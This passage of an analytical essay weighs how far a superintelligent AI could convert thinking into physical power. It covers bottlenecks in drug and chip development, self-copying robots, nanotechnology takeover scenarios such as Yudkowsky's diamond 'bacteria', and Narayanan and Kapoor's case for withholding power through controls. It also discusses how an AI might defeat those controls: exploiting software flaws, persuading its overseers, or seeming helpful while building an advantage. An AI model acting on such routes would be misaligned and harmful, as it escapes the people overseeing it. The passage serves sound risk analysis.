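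Sotala concludes that no AI could make a single plan that allowed for everything that might happen. It could still adapt to events faster and better than its human opponents, just as a chess master can beat a beginner without working out the whole game in advance. The comparison with human opponents assumes that they have no help. By the time such an AI existed, people would probably have other capable AI systems to help them detect and oppose it, a possibility Sotala mentions but does not analyze.

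## Whether intelligence can be turned into power over the world

A superintelligence might work out how to cure a disease and still be unable to make the drug, test it or persuade anyone to take it. Mathematics and physics allow minds far beyond the human level, but power over the world also requires materials, machines, time and other people's cooperation. How godlike a superintelligence could become depends on how far better thinking can make up for a shortage of these.

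### When more intelligence stops helping

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks people should ask about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. The idea is modelled on the marginal return to labour, the economists' term for the benefit of adding one more worker. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from hiring more pilots.

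Amodei set out the idea in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, which has the same title as the critical account of Kurzweil's forecasts. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has no body, but it can order materials, control laboratory equipment and direct people. He thinks even this AI would face five limits.

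| Limit | Example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the physical world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Laboratory tests that replace tests on animals |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them | A bigger particle accelerator |
| Complexity | Thousands of chemical processes in the body affect one another | Tools that isolate one effect, though these would not make chaotic systems predictable |
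| Human institutions | Clinical trials have to follow legal rules | Better-run trials, or places with simpler rules |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei expects these limits to slow AI most at first and less later, as AI finds ways around all of them except physical law. He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. A LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that nobody can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are impossible to speed up or avoid. That is a fair objection to any claim that the limits are permanent, but Amodei doesn't claim that about most of them, and his forecast depends on how long they would last.

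### Thinkism and the three-week boat

The writer Kevin Kelly had made a blunter version of the argument in *Thinkism* (2008). "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that people or machines can solve problems just by thinking about them cleverly enough. He imagines a smarter-than-human AI appearing on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, in 2045, and says "not much" would happen the next day. He argues that no AI could find out how cells age by reading the existing research, because the research doesn't contain enough data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells.

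Kelly underestimated how much an AI can get from existing data. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed about 80 years to produce what AlphaFold produced in one year. But AlphaFold could replace further experiments only because it had learned from well over 100,000 structures that researchers had measured over several decades.

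In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), the engineer George Hotz argues from his experience of manufacturing that "you cannot take over the world with tokens", the pieces of text that language models produce. His company makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone. He describes suppliers who send the wrong part, products that fail after twenty minutes and chips that warp in the soldering oven. Shipping parts from China by boat takes three weeks, and making a chip takes three months, with people "barely in the loop".

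But better thinking would help with many of Hotz's problems. A more careful engineer would catch more faulty parts and design boards that warp less. Boats would still take as long to cross the Pacific, but a company can pay for air freight. The three months in the chip factory would remain, which is a good reason to doubt that AI could transform the world in a weekend, but hardly counts against a transformation over ten years.

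### One drug from idea to approval

To see how much of the delay comes from thinking, suppose a new drug takes twelve years. The figures below, in years, are illustrative assumptions. "Thinking" includes planning, analysis and paperwork, and "waiting" includes time spent on cells, animals, patients and official procedures.

| Stage | Thinking | Waiting | Waiting with better experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
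| Finding what to target in the body | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Designing and choosing a molecule | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Testing on animals and making supplies | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Small trials in people | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Large trial in people | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Review by the regulator | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 2.5 |

If a share *p* of the time is thinking, and AI does the thinking *n* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

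S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is 5/12. AI that thinks ten times as fast would cut the total from 12 years to 7.5, a speed-up of 1.6. If thinking took no time, the total would be 7 years, a speed-up of only 1.7. The early stages would shrink most. The trials in people would still take more than four years, because patients would take as long as before to get better or worse.

The result would be different for a chip. Suppose engineers spend 18 months designing a chip, then need two attempts to manufacture it, at three months each. If thinking were instant, the project would take six months instead of 24, making it four times as fast. If the design were also good enough to work the first time, the project would take three months, or eight times as fast as the original, even though the factory is no quicker. This assumes that the factory already exists, since building a new one would add years.

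### Fewer experiments, and more at once

The 1.7-fold figure for the drug assumes that cleverer researchers would run the same experiments, but they might need far fewer. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. The number of patients needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many.

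He points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks a drug that works very well could take about a year from start to finish. The last column of the table gives a more cautious estimate. If thinking is instant and researchers also choose better targets, repeat fewer tests and need shorter trials, the drug takes two and a half years, almost five times as fast as before.

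Some of the waiting would be hard to remove. COVID-19 was spreading so widely that the vaccine trials produced results quickly, but researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease might have to wait years for enough people to fall ill. Testing for safety also requires many patients. If a side effect strikes one patient in a thousand, researchers need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. AI could reduce that number only by predicting the side effect reliably from other evidence, and researchers would have to test those predictions first.

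A field can also advance much faster than any single project in it, because many projects can run at the same time. The limit is how many discoveries have to come one after another. If each drug takes twelve years and builds on the last, a century allows about eight.

| Time for each drug | Time for eight in a row |
|---|---|
| 12 years, as assumed now | 96 years |
| 7 years, with instant thinking | 56 years |
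| 2.5 years, with better experiments too | 20 years |
| 1 year, Amodei's figure for a drug that works very well | 8 years |

Amodei predicts that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. If the eight drugs in this example really must be developed one after another, each would have to take only a year, as he suggests, but discoveries that don't depend on one another could happen at the same time. The example also supports his doubts about fitting a century of progress into a single year, which would leave about six weeks for each drug.

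His main evidence that thinking is the bottleneck comes from the history of biology. He estimates that the field gains about one major new tool or technique a year, and that together these drive more than half of its progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Some could also have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

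The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because people remember the neglected ideas that worked. In the 1980s, thousands of other oddities in bacteria may have looked just as promising. An AI would still have had to work out which one to pursue, or test many of them.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar forecast for technology as a whole. They think a century's worth of progress in ten years, or far more, is more likely than not once AI matches human researchers, provided that nobody agrees to slow down. They use the same kind of growth equation as the models of AI research, in which ideas get harder to find and extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. With their values for the whole economy (λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4), the calculation runs:

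1. To make progress ten times as fast straight away, research effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
2. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort then has to grow by 40% a year instead of the usual 4%. Over ten years, that multiplies it by about 29.
3. Altogether, effort has to rise about 620-fold.

In their conservative scenario, the research effort supplied by AI grows fivefold a year, reaching about ten million times its original size after a decade. According to the equation, that is enough for more than 300 years of progress.

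The equation counts only thinking, so they also consider a version in which thinking supplies 70% of research, and physical work and equipment supply the other 30%. If physical work and equipment stay fixed, thinking has to grow about 7,400-fold instead of 620-fold. They allow for 10,000-fold growth, which is still far below ten-million-fold.

However, this version assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories, which is the point in dispute. The formula sets the elasticity of substitution between thinking and laboratories at 1. If it were 0.5, even unlimited thinking with the same laboratories would raise total research effort only 3.3-fold. At 0.8, the limit would be about 123-fold, well short of 620. MacAskill and Moorhouse also tried a harsher formula, in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. They concede that if ideas also get harder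 to find under that formula, the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear".

They have good replies to the objection that laboratory work would limit progress. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. It could also make new discoveries from existing data, as AlphaFold did. Companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, so laboratory capacity would not stay fixed. They accept that the decade of fast progress might begin only after a lag of a few years.

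Their forecast is also an average across fields. They say a century of progress could happen even if medicine made no progress, as long as mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced enough. That is plausible, since AI has already made extraordinary progress in mathematics. But a century of progress concentrated in such fields would bring much less power over the physical world than the last century did, which produced antibiotics, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons.

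### Robots that build robots

The physical limits would loosen much faster if machines could make more machines without human labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion. Factories have always needed workers, so a company that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. Robots that could do the workers' jobs, including building robots, would remove that limit.

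One estimate of how fast automated industry could grow starts from how long factories take to build. Excluding time for permits, a power plant or advanced factory takes about one to three years, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. Suppose an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and owners use three-quarters of their factories to build more. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, doubling about every two and a half years.

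Robots might multiply faster than factories. The best humanoid robots cost about $100,000 when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote. A robot that works nearly all day and night could replace about five people, each paid $50,000 a year. After $25,000 of running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months. If owners spent all the profits on more robots, and manufacturers could keep up, the number of robots would double about twice a year. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, would take five years, compared with 25 at the factories' rate.

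The rate calculated for robots is optimistic. It assumes a robot as good as a human worker, but in 2025 its authors compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an "extremely drunk person". Wages would also fall as robots took over the work, which would reduce the profit from each new robot. And factories need motors, copper and electricity from suppliers who may not grow as fast.

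Much faster growth is physically possible. Fruit flies, which have brains, limbs and digestion, can double their total mass in less than a week. But they eat food that other living things have already made, and they don't need microchips.

Robots' progress with ordinary tasks may be the best guide to when they could start this process. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots well enough by 2027 to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right, AI could be superhuman at most intellectual work for years before it could run an industrial economy without people.

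### Nanotechnology as a shortcut

Molecular nanotechnology, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler popularised in the 1980s, would make most of these delays irrelevant. Tiny machines would assemble molecules in a chosen pattern and could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. A superintelligence that could make such machines quickly would not need ordinary factories.

Kelly quotes a scenario from the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. An AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours and works out how to design artificial proteins. It emails rush orders to laboratories and two days later receives proteins that "self-assemble" into a device controlled by sound, which then builds more advanced devices. In 2022 Yudkowsky gave a darker version, in which an AI secretly makes diamond-like "bacteria" that copy themselves using sunlight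 and air, spread around the world and kill everybody at once. He presented this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since it might think of something better.

Yudkowsky's strongest evidence is that every cell contains molecular machines that copy themselves, which shows that the laws of physics allow them. Evolution found these machines by blind trial and error, and he expects an intelligent designer to do much better. He thinks machines with diamond's strong bonds could far outperform proteins, which rely on weak forces to hold their folded shapes.

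The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal disputed this in a series of essays in 2023. He found almost no research on anything like diamond bacteria. Most of the work on building diamond structures molecule by molecule was computer simulation by a few enthusiasts, and laboratory research was still very far from a working machine. He also pointed out that a protein's chain already has strong bonds. The weak forces are useful because they let the chain fold itself into shape, which a block of diamond cannot do.

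He also doubts that an AI could replace the experiments with simulations. The computation needed for an exact quantum simulation generally grows exponentially with the number of particles. Chemists therefore use approximations and need experiments to find out where these go wrong. AI may find much better approximations, but it would still have to establish that they worked for machines unlike anything in existing data.

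The history of protein research supports both sides. The Singularity Institute's 2008 scenario treated protein folding as the main intellectual obstacle, and AI has since learned to predict most protein shapes and to design new proteins. Yudkowsky was right that a machine could do this. But these advances have not led to a working nanofactory, and the hardest step in the scenario now seems to be getting from a known shape to a machine that does useful work. AlphaFold also had decades of measurements to learn from, and nobody has comparable data on diamond machines.

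The dispute is therefore largely about how many rounds of trial and error an AI would need. If one batch of proteins is enough, the scenario takes days. If the AI needs a hundred batches, and each takes a week to order, make and test, the scenario takes almost two years, during which somebody might notice what it is doing. Cells are good evidence that self-copying molecular machines are possible, but nobody has shown that any intelligence could design a new kind from existing data and have it work on the first try.

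### Outmatching people without being all-powerful

These arguments mostly concern absolute power, meaning how much an AI could change the world. Danger to people depends more on relative power, meaning whether the AI would get its way if people opposed it. An AI could be far from godlike and still be more powerful than its opponents.

Many physical limits would apply equally to people and a superintelligence. If a chip takes three months to make, both have to wait three months. The side that makes better decisions could still have a large advantage, just as one of two generals whose armies march at the same speed may choose much better where to send his troops. But people would start far ahead because they own the factories, power stations and weapons. A newly built superintelligence would have only what people gave it and what it could get by persuading, paying or tricking them.

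*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Erik Hoel, accepts that a shortage of materials might be the main limit on a young AI and that no AI could solve every problem. But it argues that an AI would only need to be better than people at the problems that decide a conflict, and that the AI could take years to get there if it seemed helpful in the meantime.

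Amodei does not treat the limits as a guarantee of safety. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay about AI's risks, he writes that the AI that raises "civilizational concerns" for him is the same powerful AI he described in 2024. Kelly, by contrast, ends his essay by telling readers that they can relax. His argument is a good reason not to expect immortality the day after superintelligence arrives, but it has little bearing on who would win a conflict.

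A group can have great power because others depend on it, even without superior intelligence or technology. In early 1974, industrial action by Britain's coal miners, on top of an oil shortage, led the government to limit most businesses to three days of electricity a week. The miners had this leverage because they could withhold work that everybody else relied on. An AI that ran power grids, hospitals and payment systems could have the same kind of leverage, and could use it in an afternoon, even if developing a new drug still took it seven years.

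At first, people and AI would depend on each other. An AI needs electricity and replacement chips, so destroying the economy would also destroy the AI. That would restrain it as long as it needed people to keep the machines running. Slow progress in robotics would therefore make people safer as well as delaying the benefits of AI, though an AI that needed people might still be able to coerce them.

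### Withholding power from capable systems

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people could also refuse to give AI so much power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they argue that people have gained it mainly through knowledge and tools. By the same reasoning, an AI's capability gives it power only if somebody connects it to bank accounts, machines or weapons.

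On their account, a catastrophe needs two steps: a capable AI has to gain a lot of power, and then people have to lose control of it. Researchers who worry about superintelligence often assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to make powerful AI want what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the first step. They borrow methods from other kinds of engineering:

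- The rule of least privilege gives a system access only to what its task requires.
- Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.
- Audits test it before and during use.
- Reversible actions let people undo its mistakes.

They don't want a person to approve every decision, because people would soon approve everything without looking. They also doubt that AI could outwit people so well that they couldn't resist it. They predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained teams with simple tools at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. Superhuman persuasion would be a serious problem for their approach, because an AI could then persuade the people who control its access to give it more.

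Many organisations already restrict what their employees and software can do, so restricting AI in this way does not depend on a scientific breakthrough. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the limits on an AI's power are, and should be, outside the system. An AI can't get a banking licence or a permit to build a factory by improving its own design, so they do not expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

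Narayanan (2026) is more cautious in *What will be left for us to work on?* He still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and he hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI working together. But he now says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, and that people should take this possibility seriously. METR's finding that AI is probably already speeding up research at Anthropic makes that exception more important than it was in 2025.

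One answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a control works only if the AI cannot break it. Many of their controls are software, and Williams notes that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software in 2026. Defenders can use the same systems to find and fix flaws first, but an attacker needs only one flaw they missed.

A more basic answer is that people may not want to withhold power. A company that lets AI make decisions without waiting for approval may beat one that doesn't, and a country that lets robots build factories without years of permits may outgrow its neighbours. MacAskill and Moorhouse say of such rules that "it only takes a few countries to break ranks". Narayanan and Kapoor reply that regulators have stopped races of this kind before. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they regard as the most careful of four leading companies,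 has done best, while Cruise took a more aggressive approach and lost its licence.

Cars are a favourable example, because accidents are visible and a regulator can order a company's cars off the road. No regulator has that authority over rival armies, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They also acknowledge that one enormous company could cause a disaster before market pressure or regulation stopped it. Their approach therefore looks strongest for ordinary businesses under a working government, and weakest where competitors fear they will lose if they hold back.

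Even where people can withhold power from an AI system, they have to do so before they depend on it. A hospital whose doctors still diagnose patients themselves can switch off a faulty AI the same day. A hospital that stopped employing such doctors ten years ago would have to keep the AI running while it trained new ones.
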